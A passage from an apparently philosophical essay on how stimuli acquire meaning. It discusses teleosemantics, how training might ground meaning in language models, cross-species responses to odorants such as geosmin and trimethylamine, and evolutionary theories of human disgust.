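Larissa Albantakis also looks to a system's present organisation, but to its internal wiring rather than its survival. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated organisms, or animats, that lived in a grid 16 squares wide and 36 high. Blocks fell towards them one at a time, drifting left or right. An animat gained fitness by catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. Its brain could have up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them, and began with no connections. Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations, and 13 ended with animats that never made a mistake.

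Albantakis compares two of the perfect brains. In one, signals pass only forwards, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In the other, two hidden elements also influence each other. She applies integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Its measure, Φ, is roughly how much information about its own causes and effects a system loses when divided at its weakest point. Φ is zero for the forward-only brain and above zero for the linked pair. Albantakis concludes that only the linked pair is an entity in its own right, for which something could have meaning, and that the forward-only brain is a series of switches that an observer has chosen to group together.

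The two strains evolved under the same rule and did equally well, so teleosemantics gives no obvious reason to attribute meaning to one and deny it to the other, as Albantakis does. The experiment shows that selection for the same behaviour can produce different wiring. The claim that the wiring matters for meaning comes from integrated information theory, so someone who rejects the theory can accept all the results and still reject her distinction. Albantakis doesn't believe that her linked animats have goals of their own, because the linked pair has at most three mechanisms and she thinks real goals would need a great many more.

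Linked wiring gave no clear advantage in the simple task, where 6 of the 13 strains that performed perfectly had it. In a harder task, where the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid blocks of sizes 4 and 5, they evolved more integrated brains. Albantakis suggests that such brains do more with fewer parts, although a forward-only network with enough elements and time could in principle solve any task.

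A third account gives both present organisation and history a role. Van Hateren (2013), in *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, argues that ordinary natural selection produces only apparent goals. To have a real goal, an organism must estimate its own fitness and use that estimate. In the model, an organism's offspring mutate more when its estimate is low and less when it is high, so lineages tend to leave bad situations and stay in good ones. In simulated contests, populations that adjusted their mutation rate in this way gradually displaced populations with a fixed rate. Van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents*, holds that this estimate is about the organism's true fitness, and that other inner states get their meaning from their role in the estimate. Because the estimate can be wrong, this account allows for error,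 which the viability measure does not. But van Hateren relies on past selection to explain why estimates match true fitness. It is also unclear whether a machine that did not reproduce itself could have states with this kind of meaning.

### Training in place of selection

A large language model has no evolutionary ancestors, but unlike Swampman it has a history. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical weights so that its outputs score better. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers whether this history is enough for meaning, using Shea's list of processes that can preserve useful behaviour: natural selection, contribution to the persistence of a single organism or system, and learning from feedback. Training looks like learning from feedback, but it remains open what the model's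 inner states have the function of tracking as a result.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can connect a language model's internal states to the world. They say a state must carry information about a thing and have a history that gave it the function of carrying that information. Models can meet the first requirement through text, because the people who wrote it were dealing with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it, and language models also get their information from other people.

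The second requirement is harder to meet. Developers first train a model to predict the next word or part of a word, and its success depends only on the text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by criteria that usually include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the language model the function of stating facts, so that a false answer is a misrepresentation, but they do not claim that the model understands anything.

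*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* draws a different conclusion from the same kind of theory. It holds that the inner states of a model trained only on prediction represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training shifts them towards representing what people believe. Suppose everyone who ranks a model's answers thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training will then reward "Sydney" and penalise "Canberra", so the scores follow the raters' beliefs even when they are false.

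This is much the same problem as the frog's. Truth and the raters' approval usually go together, as food and small dark things do, and each helps to explain why training favoured the states it did. A follower of Millikan could say that the users of an answer need it to be true, and a follower of Neander could reply that training responds only to approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière's case is stronger where scores don't depend on anyone's opinion, for example when a computer runs a program the model has written and checks the result. It is weakest for questions where the raters share a mistake.

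Other recent papers doubt that history can explain meaning. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the concern that a historical account makes reference too thin, reducing it to a chain from a word in the output, through the training data, to somebody's use of the word and then to an object. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that teleosemantics explains what a state represents only if a system organised to use such states already exists. A network begins training with random weights, so on this objection something else has to explain how the first users of its signals arose. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for an alternative to functions that derive from a system's past. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts Coelho Mollo and Millière's view of which kind of link to the world matters,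 but argues that they have not shown that language models have it.

The result of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test depends on the timescale. If someone scrambled everything a stored model encodes about capital cities, its file would still be on the disk an hour later, so over an hour that information would be worth as little to the model as a rock's information is to the rock. Over several years, a company might delete a model that answered badly and keep one that answered well, so the same information could help the model last. But it would help only because people found it useful, whereas a bird's memory of its food directly helps keep the bird alive.

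## How different species respond to the same stimulus

Researchers can test whether a stimulus means the same thing to every organism by giving one molecule to several species and comparing their behaviour, although such experiments can't settle the dispute over the frog's signal. A strict test would show which act is best for each species, but most experiments measure only valence, for example by timing how long an animal sniffs something or recording where it lays its eggs. Researchers then infer the molecule's value to the animal from what they know about the animal's food, enemies and young.

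Two species can differ in valence because one lacks a receptor for the molecule. They can also differ in wiring, if both have the receptor but its signals lead to approach in one brain and retreat in the other. Or they can differ in valuation, if the molecule indicates something that helps one species and harms the other. A difference in valuation still requires a difference in the nervous system, or the animals would behave alike, but it also explains why selection would have favoured that difference.

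### Trimethylamine in mice and rats

Trimethylamine gives rotting fish much of its smell. Gut bacteria also make it, and in most animals a liver enzyme turns it into an odourless compound. Male house mice suppress the gene for this enzyme, so trimethylamine ends up in their urine. In *Synchronous evolution of an odor biosynthesis pathway and behavioral response*, Li, Korzan and colleagues (2012) traced this change through the mouse family tree and found that production rose more than a thousandfold in the house mouse's lineage after it split from the lineage of *Mus caroli*, an Asian rice-field mouse.

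The smell attracts house mice and repels rats. Stephen Liberles, who led the research, says in Harvard Medical School's *Scents sensibilities* that rats find it more aversive than any other chemical his group has tested.

Mice, rats and people respond differently to trimethylamine, even though all three have a working receptor for it, called TAAR5. Li and colleagues found that mice bred without TAAR5 were no longer attracted to the molecule. Rats avoid it at a concentration that attracts mice, and most people dislike the smell. In *Human Trace Amine-Associated Receptor TAAR5 Can Be Activated by Trimethylamine*, Wallrabenstein, Kuklan and colleagues (2013) put the human receptor into cultured cells and frog eggs and found that trimethylamine activated it.

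The cause must therefore lie beyond this one receptor. Harvard Medical School lists three possibilities. Evolution may have rewired the connections between TAAR5 and the rest of the mouse brain. Mice may have lost other receptors that once made the smell aversive. Or each mouse may learn to like the smell, overriding an inborn aversion. In Harvard Gazette's *Something doesn't smell right* (2014), Liberles said that neural circuits seem to change from species to species but that nobody knew how.

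Learning is hard to rule out, because laboratory mice grow up among other mice. In *Combinatorial effects of odorants on mouse behavior*, Saraiva, Kondoh and colleagues (2016) used males that had never taken part in a smell test, but they acknowledge that the mice could have already encountered some of the odours through littermates, bedding or food. They gave each mouse three minutes with filter paper holding either an odorant or water, and timed how long it investigated the paper. Trimethylamine attracted the mice, even when diluted ten-thousandfold.

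The mice were indifferent to other molecules that activate TAAR5 at similar concentrations. They were also indifferent to trimethylamine mixed with a fox odour that mice normally avoid, as if the attraction and aversion had cancelled out. TAAR5 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the attraction, and the mouse's brain must combine its signals with those of other receptors.

Whether an odour attracts or repels can also depend on its concentration. The fox odour became attractive when Saraiva and colleagues diluted it enough. *Contribution of individual olfactory receptors to odor-induced attractive or aversive behavior* (Horio, Murata and colleagues, 2019) describes another molecule that attracts mice at low concentrations and repels them at higher ones. A faint smell and a strong one could reasonably be counted as different stimuli, so these cases are compatible with fixed meaning.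 That reasoning doesn't explain the trimethylamine result, because rats and mice respond differently to it at the same concentration.

House mice are attracted to the smell of trimethylamine and rats avoid it, but this doesn't show that each species is responding appropriately. To a mouse, the smell may indicate a male of its own species. Rats eat mice, so a rat that followed the smell might find a meal, and avoiding it could lower the rat's fitness. Liberles's group speculates that mice first benefited from the smell because it kept rats away, and that their attraction to it evolved afterwards. If so, the mice were exploiting an aversion that rats already had, perhaps to rotting food.

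### Geosmin, the smell of soil

Many bacteria and some fungi produce geosmin, which gives wet earth its smell. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, geosmin activates a single class of sensory cells, which carry a receptor called Or56a and connect to one small relay station in the brain. *Drosophila* researchers regard this circuit as a dedicated alarm. According to *Gal4 drivers of the geosmin receptor Or56a exhibit ectopic expression*, geosmin itself doesn't poison flies, but toxic moulds and bacteria give it off, and its smell deters flies from feeding or laying eggs. The response may be less specific at high concentrations. *Differential Coding of Fruit, Leaf, and Microbial Odours* reports broader brain activity that did not include the usual relay station, in an experiment that used far more geosmin than flies need to detect it.

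Melo, Wolff and colleagues (2019), in *Geosmin Attracts Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes to Oviposition Sites*, tested the same molecule on the mosquito that spreads yellow fever. They put 20 mated females in a cage with two dishes of water, one containing a trace of geosmin, and counted the eggs after three days. Over six trials the geosmin dish received an average of 593 eggs and the plain dish 191. They express such results as an index,

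(T − C) ÷ (T + C)

where T is the number of eggs in the treated dish and C the number in the control dish. It runs from −1 for complete avoidance to 1 for complete preference, and these averages give about 0.51. Mutant mosquitoes with a defective sense of smell laid 167 and 124 eggs, which gives about 0.15, and their preference was not statistically different from zero.

Further trials show that geosmin affects where the females lay eggs in a more natural setting. They preferred water containing a geosmin-producing strain of cyanobacteria, by 532 eggs to 166. They had no preference for water containing a strain that makes no geosmin, with counts of 157 and 140. When the experimenters added geosmin to the second strain and let the mosquitoes choose between the two strains, the counts were nearly equal, at 822 and 789. The effect was much weaker in outdoor traps around Miami. Traps with the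 middle of three doses collected an average of 35 eggs, compared with 26 in plain traps, and the other two doses made no clear difference.

The mosquito and the fly detect geosmin in similar ways. In the mosquito's brain, as in the fly's, only one relay station responded strongly to geosmin, and picogram amounts were enough. Melo and colleagues think that geosmin indicates microbes to both species but that the microbes differ in value to them. Mosquito larvae eat aquatic microbes, while fly larvae may encounter harmful ones. In the payoff formula, the two species have similar probabilities but different payoffs.

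This is the clearest case of species valuing the same stimulus differently, though the evidence has gaps. "Microbes" loosely covers both mould on a fruit and cyanobacteria in a puddle. The geosmin-producing strain in the experiment also makes two toxins, and some cyanobacteria kill these mosquitoes. Melo and colleagues suggest that the larvae may tolerate the toxins, or that the mosquitoes may distinguish harmful strains from harmless ones in other ways. They counted eggs but not surviving young, so they can't say whether the females chose good sites. The mosquitoes also slightly avoided drinking sugar water that contained geosmin, so it doesn't attract them for every purpose.

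Geosmin divides other animals as well:

- Springtails, tiny soil arthropods, walk towards *Streptomyces*, a group of geosmin-producing bacteria, both in field traps and in a Y-shaped tube in the laboratory. *Integrating perspectives in actinomycete research* describes this work by Becher and colleagues, who think the bacteria benefit because springtails spread their spores.
- Fire ants avoid some soils as nesting places. When researchers added geosmin-producing bacteria to such soil, it drew significantly more queens and workers, according to *The nesting preference of an invasive ant is associated with the cues*.
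- The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* eats fewer *Streptomyces* when geosmin is present and is less likely to die as a result, so *The microbial biosynthesis of noncanonical terpenoids* treats the smell as a warning that benefits both the worm and the bacteria.

Even descriptions of the human response conflict. Melo and colleagues call the smell "quite pleasant", whereas *Maternal instincts*, a review of how mosquitoes choose where to lay their eggs, says that people typically find it unpleasant. The setting may explain the difference, because the review is discussing water, and many people who enjoy the smell in a garden after rain would not want it in their drinking water.

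### Noni fruit and chilli peppers

The fruit fly *Drosophila sechellia* lives only in the Seychelles, where it feeds and lays its eggs on noni, a fruit that poisons its relatives. One of noni's main odorants, hexanoic acid, puts *D. melanogaster* and *D. simulans* into a coma from which they can recover, according to *Genomics analysis of hexanoic acid exposure in Drosophila species*. *D. sechellia* survives it. The three species are closely related. *D. sechellia* split from *D. simulans* about 250,000 years ago and from *D. melanogaster* about three million years ago, according to *Evolution of olfactory circuits in insects*.

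Noni's smell strongly attracts *D. sechellia*, while the same review describes the other two species as neutral or slightly attracted. Matsuo, Sugaya and colleagues (2007) report in *Odorant-Binding Proteins OBP57d and OBP57e Affect Taste Perception and Host-Plant Preference* that noni's acids repel the other species. Both could be right, because the whole fruit gives off many molecules besides these acids, and a fly may approach the fruit by smell but reject it on contact.

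Matsuo and colleagues also found part of the cause. They disabled two genes in *D. melanogaster* that code for odorant-binding proteins, which help carry molecules to the receptors. This changed the flies' response to the two acids. They then inserted the corresponding genes from *D. simulans* or *D. sechellia*, and the flies' choice of where to lay eggs shifted towards that of the species the genes came from.

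These flies resemble the imaginary man with the dung fly's tastes. Unless the transplanted genes also made them resistant to noni, the experiment changed what they sought without changing the fruit's value to them by the fitness standard, because noni was still as poisonous to them as before.

These two genes alone do not explain the difference between the species. Álvarez-Ocaña, Shahandeh and colleagues (2023), in *Odor-regulated oviposition behavior in an ecological specialist*, found that *D. sechellia* almost stopped laying eggs when it lost its sense of smell, whereas *D. melanogaster* did not. They propose that *D. sechellia* must smell noni before it will act on the fruit's taste. The two species therefore seem to use the same senses in different ways.

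Capsaicin, which makes chilli peppers hot, activates TRPV1 in mammals, a receptor on pain nerves that also responds to heat. *A single TRPV1 amino acid controls species sensitivity to capsaicin* traces differences in sensitivity between species to one amino acid in this receptor. The chicken's version doesn't respond to capsaicin. *Monograph of wild and cultivated chili peppers (Capsicum L., Solanaceae)* lists five rodent species that capsaicin repels and nine kinds of bird insensitive to it, including pigeons, parrots and starlings.

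The chilli plant probably benefits from this difference. Packrats and cactus mice destroy chilli seeds when they eat them, but the seeds germinate well after passing through the curve-billed thrasher, a bird. Under the "directed deterrence" hypothesis, capsaicin evolved because it deters animals that destroy the seeds but not those that spread them.

The tree shrew, a small mammal related to primates, readily eats spicy plants, as birds do. *Molecular mechanism of the tree shrew's insensitivity to spiciness* attributes this to a single mutation in the animal's TRPV1 gene. Selection may have favoured the mutation because it widens the tree shrew's diet to include a spicy pepper plant that grows where it lives. Many people with normal TRPV1 receptors also enjoy eating chillies, so a person can come to seek out the burning itself.

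Capsaicin is weaker evidence than geosmin that a stimulus's meaning varies between species. If birds cannot detect capsaicin, it is not a stimulus for them, and only the fruit as a whole has a different value for birds and mammals. The mammals' response may also be a false alarm, since capsaicin activates a heat receptor when nothing is hot. The tree shrew's apparent success with spicy plants suggests that some of the mammals that avoid them are passing up good food.

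### Carbon dioxide and the hungry worm

The same stimulus can attract an animal at one time and repel it at another, as happened with the salt-deprived rats. A well-fed adult *C. elegans* crawls away from carbon dioxide, but a starved one crawls towards it. Well-fed worms also approach the gas if they grew up in high concentrations of it (Frausto, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, *cGMP signaling regulates context-dependent sensory valence in C. elegans*).

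In all these worms, a pair of sensory cells called BAG neurons detects carbon dioxide, and the reversal happens further along the pathway. In worms raised with little carbon dioxide, the gas inhibits a type of neuron called AIY and excites two others, RIA and RIG. In worms raised with a lot of it, the gas excites AIY, inhibits RIA and has no effect on RIG. *The role of carbon dioxide in nematode behaviour and physiology* concludes that a single pathway produces both attraction and repulsion, and that experience changes how its cells respond.

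Hunger makes worms approach carbon dioxide partly through other mechanisms. Frausto and colleagues found that worms raised with a lot of carbon dioxide need an enzyme called EGL-4 to be attracted to the gas, while starved worms do not. Young worms in poor conditions can also enter a tough, non-feeding stage called the dauer. Dauers approach the gas too, while well-fed adults retreat from it. Yet *Differential processing of a chemosensory cue across life stages* reports that RIG and AIY neurons respond to carbon dioxide in much the same way in both, so recording only these two types of cell would not show whether a worm would approach or retreat.

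Carbon dioxide comes from almost anything that breathes, including the bacteria that worms eat and animals that might eat worms. A starving worm has more to gain by finding bacteria and less to lose by taking a risk, which would explain why hunger reverses the response. This is plausible, but these experiments on cells and enzymes don't test it. Whatever the reason, the reversal poses a problem for the claim that a stimulus has one meaning for each species.

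Whether a stimulus attracts or repels an animal can also depend on which sense organ detects it. According to *The taste response to ammonia in Drosophila*, ammonia attracts fruit flies when they smell it and repels them when they taste it, while carbon dioxide does the opposite.

### Looming, bitterness and heat

Some stimuli produce similar responses in very different animals. When a dark disc expands on a screen above a mouse, the mouse runs for shelter or freezes. Monkeys, fish, crabs and flies also flee or dodge expanding shapes, and human babies blink and pull back their heads. A shrinking disc has much less effect. The pattern makes sense, because an image that grows quickly on the eye usually comes from something on a collision course.

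The response to a looming shape depends on what the animal is doing. A standing fruit fly takes off when a shape looms in front of it, but a flying one may stretch out its legs to land on the shape. A predator closing in on its prey also sees the prey grow larger, but it has to keep approaching to catch it.

Animals as different as people and fruit flies reject bitter substances such as quinine. Newborn babies grimace at them, so the response doesn't have to be learned from bad meals. Many plant poisons taste bitter, so refusing bitter food is often wise. Plant-eating mammals, however, tend to tolerate more bitterness than meat-eaters, since almost everything they could eat contains some. Whales and dolphins have lost most of their bitter receptors, and human adults learn to enjoy coffee and beer.

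A description such as "animals avoid bitter things" can also make species' responses look more alike than they are. Bitter substances share no single chemical structure. Scientists group them largely because they activate receptors that trigger rejection. To test whether a stimulus means the same thing to every species, a researcher has to choose a particular molecule, such as quinine, and see which species detect and reject it.

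"Damaging heat" has the same defect, since "damaging" already means bad for the organism concerned. Temperature is a neutral description, and the same temperature can affect organisms differently. Water at 60 °C scalds a person, while some microbes from hot springs and deep-sea vents need higher temperatures to grow. Animals differ less, but their heat sensors still vary with their way of life. According to the TRPV1 study, vampire bats and zebrafish have versions of the receptor that respond at lower temperatures than the human one, and use them to detect sources of heat. Moderate warmth can therefore be a reason for a vampire bat to approach. Ground squirrels and camels have versions with low sensitivity, which suits hot places.

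### Smells that people and mice both like

Mandairon and colleagues reported in 2009 that mice spent longer investigating the odours that people rated as more pleasant, although the last common ancestor of mice and people lived tens of millions of years ago. Trimethylamine is an exception to this agreement, and Saraiva and colleagues found others when they tested 73 odorants on mice. Propionic acid, which smells sharp and rancid to people, attracted the mice, but compounds resembling vanillin, the main odorant of vanilla, did not. Sniffing time is also an uncertain measure of liking, since an animal may linger over a smell because it is unfamiliar.

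People from different societies tend to agree about which smells are pleasant. In a 2022 study by Arshamian and colleagues, 225 people from nine non-Western societies, including hunter-gatherers and city dwellers, ranked a set of odorants by pleasantness. Vanillin ranked highest overall, and isovaleric acid, which smells of sweaty feet, ranked lowest. The identity of the molecule accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the rankings, culture for only 6 per cent, and differences between individuals for 54 per cent.

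The result is good evidence against the idea that each culture has its own standard of what smells good. It gives much less support to the idea that smells have fixed meanings, because people within a single society often disagreed. Experimenters also tested only a few molecules, and presented them without the food, body or place that would normally produce the smell. The agreement between cultures doesn't prove that the preferences are inborn, either. People everywhere eat ripe fruit and smell unwashed feet, so they may learn some of the same preferences.

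### Environment, ancestry or bodily needs

When many species respond to a stimulus in the same way, the stimulus may have a property that matters to every organism, as it must if its meaning lies in the environment. But the species could also have inherited the response from a common ancestor, or evolved it separately because their bodies have the same weaknesses and needs.

Researchers can separate the effects of ancestry from those of need by comparing close relatives with different ways of life. *D. sechellia* and *D. simulans* shared a common ancestor only 250,000 years ago, but only *D. sechellia* seeks noni. The tree shrew differs from nearly all other mammals in its response to spicy plants. In both cases the response has changed along with the diet, so common ancestry evidently doesn't preserve a preference for long once selection favours a different one.

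Distantly related species with similar needs can respond to the same stimulus in similar ways. Insects and mammals both reject quinine, but they detect bitterness with unrelated families of receptor proteins. They are therefore unlikely to have inherited the whole system from a common ancestor, and the need to avoid plant poisons better explains the similarity. Insects and vertebrates also both detect looming objects, but it is less certain that they evolved this ability separately. Their very different visual systems suggest that they did, but their last common ancestor may already have responded to shadows in some simple way.

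Neither comparison can distinguish a shared need from meaning that exists in the environment. To do that, researchers must find an organism that encounters the stimulus but lacks the need. Microbes that thrive in near-boiling water show that heat is bad only for organisms whose molecules fall apart in it. Geosmin and noni provide similar cases for smells. For looming, the useful cases would be animals that are seldom hurt by collisions and have no predators that attack from above. If their escape responses were weak or absent, bodily vulnerability would explain the pattern better than anything about looming shapes themselves. An animal whose ancestors lost their predators only recently would not be a fair test, because it might still have inherited their escape response.

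The odour preferences that people share with mice are the hardest to interpret, because common ancestry and similar dietary needs could each explain them. The two species have many related smell receptors, both eat a wide range of foods, and house mice have lived on human leftovers for thousands of years. Testing a mammal with a narrow diet would help separate the explanations, since its preferences should be similar to ours if they depend on ancestry but different if they depend on dietary needs. Testing a distant relative that eats much the same food as people, such as the household cockroach, would also help. If cockroaches ranked the odours in the same order as people do, common ancestry would be a poor explanation.

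## Disgust in humans

Disgust is an emotion of revulsion that motivates people to avoid contact with things such as faeces, rot and signs of disease. It became the standard example in this debate because germs are too small to see, so people can recoil only from the smell and appearance of dung, not from the bacteria in it. People found dung revolting long before anyone knew that it carried germs. Yet the smell seems foul in itself, much as the eggs seemed irresistible to James's hen.

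### Cues to invisible germs

In *Disgust*, Tybur, Lieberman and colleagues (2013) list several properties associated with germs that people can detect. A fruit's colour shows whether it has rotted. Maggots on a carcass show that the animal has been dead for some time, so microbes have had longer to colonise it. A sour taste can come from lactic acid, which bacteria produce, and bacteria grow better on wet surfaces.

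These cues can be present in harmless things and absent from infectious ones. People report disgust at fudge in the shape of faeces, apple juice in a bedpan and sterilised plastic cockroaches. Aaron Blackwell, an anthropologist who studies disgust in Ecuador, told The Seattle Times (2021) that disgust gives poor protection against COVID-19, partly because there is nothing to see and avoid. So if people have a primary aversion here, it is to the cues rather than the germs.

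### From bad food to bad character

In 1987 the psychologist Paul Rozin and his co-author April Fallon defined disgust as revulsion at the prospect of taking an offensive object into the mouth, according to PsychTable's *Core Disgust*, an entry in a catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations. They observed that nearly all such objects come from animals, and that the objects tend to make any food they touch inedible.

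Rozin later developed a larger theory with Jonathan Haidt and Clark McCauley, in which disgust grew out of distaste, an older system for rejecting toxic food, and then spread in stages. "Core disgust" at food, animals and body products protects people from disease. "Animal-reminder disgust" at sex, corpses and wounds protects them from the thought that they are animals and will die. Disgust at contact with strangers or undesirables, and at moral violations, helps maintain the social order. Culture strongly influences these later stages, since societies differ in whom they shun and what they forbid.

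Tybur and colleagues object that many other species avoid corpses, and that the risk of infection is enough to explain this. People also breathe, sleep and look after their young as other animals do, and these activities don't disgust them. A defender of the theory could answer that only some activities remind people of their animal nature. But if those activities can be identified only by the disgust they cause, the theory is circular.

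Valerie Curtis, a hygiene researcher, explained disgust from the start as a defence against infection. Curtis, de Barra and Aunger (2011) describe it in *Disgust as an adaptive system for disease avoidance behaviour* as part of a "behavioural immune system" that keeps germs out of the body. They name three kinds of learning that modify it. A person who falls ill after a meal comes to dislike the taste, as Garcia's rats did. A harmless thing can become disgusting if it repeatedly appears with a disgusting one. And people treat an object as contaminated once something disgusting has touched it. Hygiene spreads through a group as members copy the majority, and cultures extend it symbolically into manners and rules about purity.

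In *The structure and function of pathogen disgust*, Curtis and de Barra (2018) predict that if disgust evolved to prevent infection, its parts should correspond to the ways people can avoid infection. Rozin's theory gives no reason to expect this outside core disgust.

A third account, in Tybur, Lieberman and Griskevicius's *Microbes, Mating, and Morality*, divides disgust into pathogen, sexual and moral disgust, based on the problems each evolved to solve. Sexual disgust steers people away from partners who would lower their fitness, such as close relatives. This explains why the same act can arouse a person with one partner and revolt them with another. The animal-reminder theory cannot explain this difference, because the act is equally animal in both cases. According to the later paper by Tybur and colleagues, moral disgust helps people coordinate in condemning someone who breaks a rule.

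Not all researchers who favour an evolutionary account divide disgust this way. In *Consumption, contact and copulation*, Lieberman, Billingsley and Patrick (2018) propose separate programmes for what to eat, what to touch and whom to have sex with, but morality isn't one of the three.

Moral disgust is the hardest kind to connect with germs. In *Dark personality traits spark moral disgust even when nobody gets hurt*, Dolan (2026) reports three experiments in which signs of bad character, such as sadism, provoked disgust even when they harmed nobody, while harm provoked anger. Disgust was associated with avoiding the person, and anger with confronting them. Avoidance would make sense if people treat bad character as a sign of future trouble. It fits less well with the idea that moral disgust exists to communicate condemnation, because people can avoid someone without telling anybody else.

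### Weighing infection against the benefit of contact

A person who avoided every possible source of germs would never eat, touch anyone or have sex. Tybur and colleagues therefore propose that the brain weighs the risk of infection against the benefits of contact. In their model, perceptual systems detect cues, and another process uses them to estimate the probability that pathogens are present. A third process combines that estimate with other information, such as how hungry the person is, to produce an "expected value of contact". The lower this value, the stronger the disgust. They suggest that the feeling of disgust may simply be the conscious experience of this value.

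They give no equation, but a minimal version would be

E = b − p × K

The expected value of contact is E = b − pK, where b is the benefit of contact, p is the brain's estimate of the chance of infection, and K is the harm from an infection. Suppose a piece of meat smells slightly off, so that p is 0.1, and that K is 50. For a well-fed person who would gain only 2 from eating it, E is −3. For a starving person who would gain 20, E is 15. Only the well-fed person should find the meat disgusting, even though the meat and its smell are the same in both cases.

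The same equation explains why people would often be disgusted by harmless things. If a snack provides 1 unit of benefit and an infection does 50 units of harm, refusing the snack is better whenever the chance of infection is above 2 per cent. At a chance of 3 per cent, refusing would still be the better policy even though 97 of every 100 refusals would be unnecessary.

This resembles the earlier formula for the best act, except that p is now an estimate in the person's mind rather than the real frequency. The estimate also seems to be partly independent of what the person knows. Someone who watches an experimenter pour fresh apple juice into a new bedpan knows that p is close to zero, but may still not want to drink the juice.

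Some evidence suggests that disgust at a smell depends on more than the smell itself. Stevenson and Repacholi found in 2005 that an unpleasant body-related odour disgusted people less when it came from a relative than when it came from a stranger. Tybur and colleagues also expect hunger, sexual arousal and the hormone progesterone to affect disgust. A fixed link between a smell and recoil would not allow for any of these effects.

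### Children who eat off the floor

Small children show little sign of this system. Özçakan, van Leeuwen and Tybur (2026) point out in *Why (And When) Are Young Children So Bad at Avoiding Germs?* that they will eat food off the floor, suck dirty fingers and handle dirty objects without hesitation. Some of their behavior even looks like seeking out germs, even though their immune systems are immature and infection is especially dangerous at that age.

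Özçakan and colleagues give several reasons why psychologists have been unsure when children start to avoid faeces and contaminated food. Researchers have mostly studied disgust, hygiene and the understanding of contamination separately. Some only asked parents to estimate how disgusted their child would be by events the child might never have experienced. Many also grouped children whose ages differed by several years, which hides the age at which behaviour changes.

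Newborns already reject bitter tastes, but they don't seem to be revolted by dung, whatever the age at which that revulsion begins. This rules out the simplest version of the story about the dung-eater, in which a child inherits circuits that make dung repellent from birth. It doesn't rule out evolved design, because a trait can develop reliably without being present at birth, as adult teeth do. But a late start gives children years to learn from their parents' faces and scolding. Tybur and Lieberman themselves hold that people can learn to treat a new stimulus as a sign of pathogens by seeing others react to it with disgust.

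Disgust also appears to be weakest when children most need protection, which is a problem for the claim that it evolved to prevent infection. Perhaps adults' disgust protected small children well enough, because adults controlled most of what the children ate and touched. Testing this would require measuring how much dirt children swallow while adults are looking after them.

Smells allow a more direct comparison between cultures. *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* cites studies in which people agreed more about which smells are unpleasant than about which are pleasant. It also notes that the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, preferred tastes common in their diet. Both findings fit the idea that evolved design does more to fix an aversion to rot and waste than a liking for particular foods. But shared experience could produce the same pattern, because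 rot and waste are much the same everywhere while diets differ.

### Disgust and infection among the Shuar

If disgust protects people from infection, those who feel it more readily should have fewer infections. Cepon-Robins, Blackwell and colleagues tested this among the Shuar, an indigenous people of the Ecuadorian Amazon, in *Pathogen disgust sensitivity protects against infection in a high pathogen environment* (2021). They studied 75 people aged 5 to 59, from 28 households in three communities. They measured how disgusted each person was by possible sources of infection, and checked blood and faeces for signs of bacterial, viral and parasitic infection.

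People with higher disgust sensitivity had lower levels of the immune markers that indicate bacterial or viral infection, an association Cepon-Robins and colleagues call strong. The association with parasitic worms was weaker and seemed to depend on differences in how people lived.

According to University of Oregon's *UO researchers show how disgust evolved as an emotion*, some Shuar live in thatched houses with dirt floors and take their water from rivers, while others live nearer to roads and have some access to spring-fed water, refrigerators and health care. The households most involved in the market economy had the most disgust and the least infection. Better water and storage could have lowered their infections even if disgust had no effect, and could also have made people more easily disgusted. These possibilities are hard to separate because the study included only 75 people, many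 of whom shared a household.

The immune markers are also hard to interpret. Tybur and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which people who saw pictures of sneezing or pox-marked faces produced more interleukin-6, a protein involved in inflammation, but the viewers who reported more disgust produced less of it. Low inflammation in an easily disgusted person might therefore reflect both how her immune system responds and how many infections she has had.

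Other studies of disgust and health have had mixed results. Stevenson and colleagues found fewer recent infections among people who were both easily disgusted and inclined to worry about contamination, though the infections were self-reported. *Disgust Sensitivity Is Not Associated with Health in a Rural Bangladeshi Sample* found no link. More recently, *The relationship between disgust sensitivity and serum cytokine levels in non-pregnant women* followed up earlier findings from pregnant women and found no significant association between scores for pathogen or sexual disgust and levels of cytokines, the signalling proteins of the immune system. The Shuar result is the best evidence that disgust prevents infection, but it needs repeating in a larger sample that compares people with similar water and housing.

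### Is there a universal disgust face?

Cosmides and Tooby write in the primer that dung may produce a "cross-culturally universal disgust expression", in which the nose wrinkles and the tongue sticks out slightly. Tybur and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Ekman's research for the claim that disgust expressions are consistent across cultures.

Critics, including the psychologist James Russell, object to the usual way of testing this. Experimenters often show people photographs of posed faces and ask them to choose from a short list of emotion words. People can then arrive at "disgust" by eliminating the other words, so they seem to agree more than they would if they had to describe the faces themselves. The photographs also test whether people recognise an expression, not whether they make it when they smell dung.

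Supporters add that the facial expression of disgust has a function, but they disagree about what the expression looks like. Tybur and colleagues say it appears to restrict airflow through the nose, reduce the exposed surface of the eyes and keep substances out of the mouth. *How does disgust regulate social rejection?*, a review, describes flaring nostrils and a gaping mouth, which it says also reduce exposure to disease. Flared nostrils would normally let in more air, so the two descriptions cannot both support the same explanation. A gaping mouth makes more sense as a way to get rid of something already in it.

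Even if everyone made the same face when disgusted, that would show only that people express disgust the same way. Two people could wrinkle their noses identically, one at blue cheese and the other at the thought of eating beef.

### Fermented fish, cow dung and nappies

People differ a good deal in what disgusts them. Some Swedes look forward to surströmming, herring that has fermented until it stinks, and many visitors can't stay in the room with it. The Shuar drink manioc beer as a staple, from shared bowls. In parts of rural India, people plaster floors and walls with cow dung and burn dried cakes of it as fuel.

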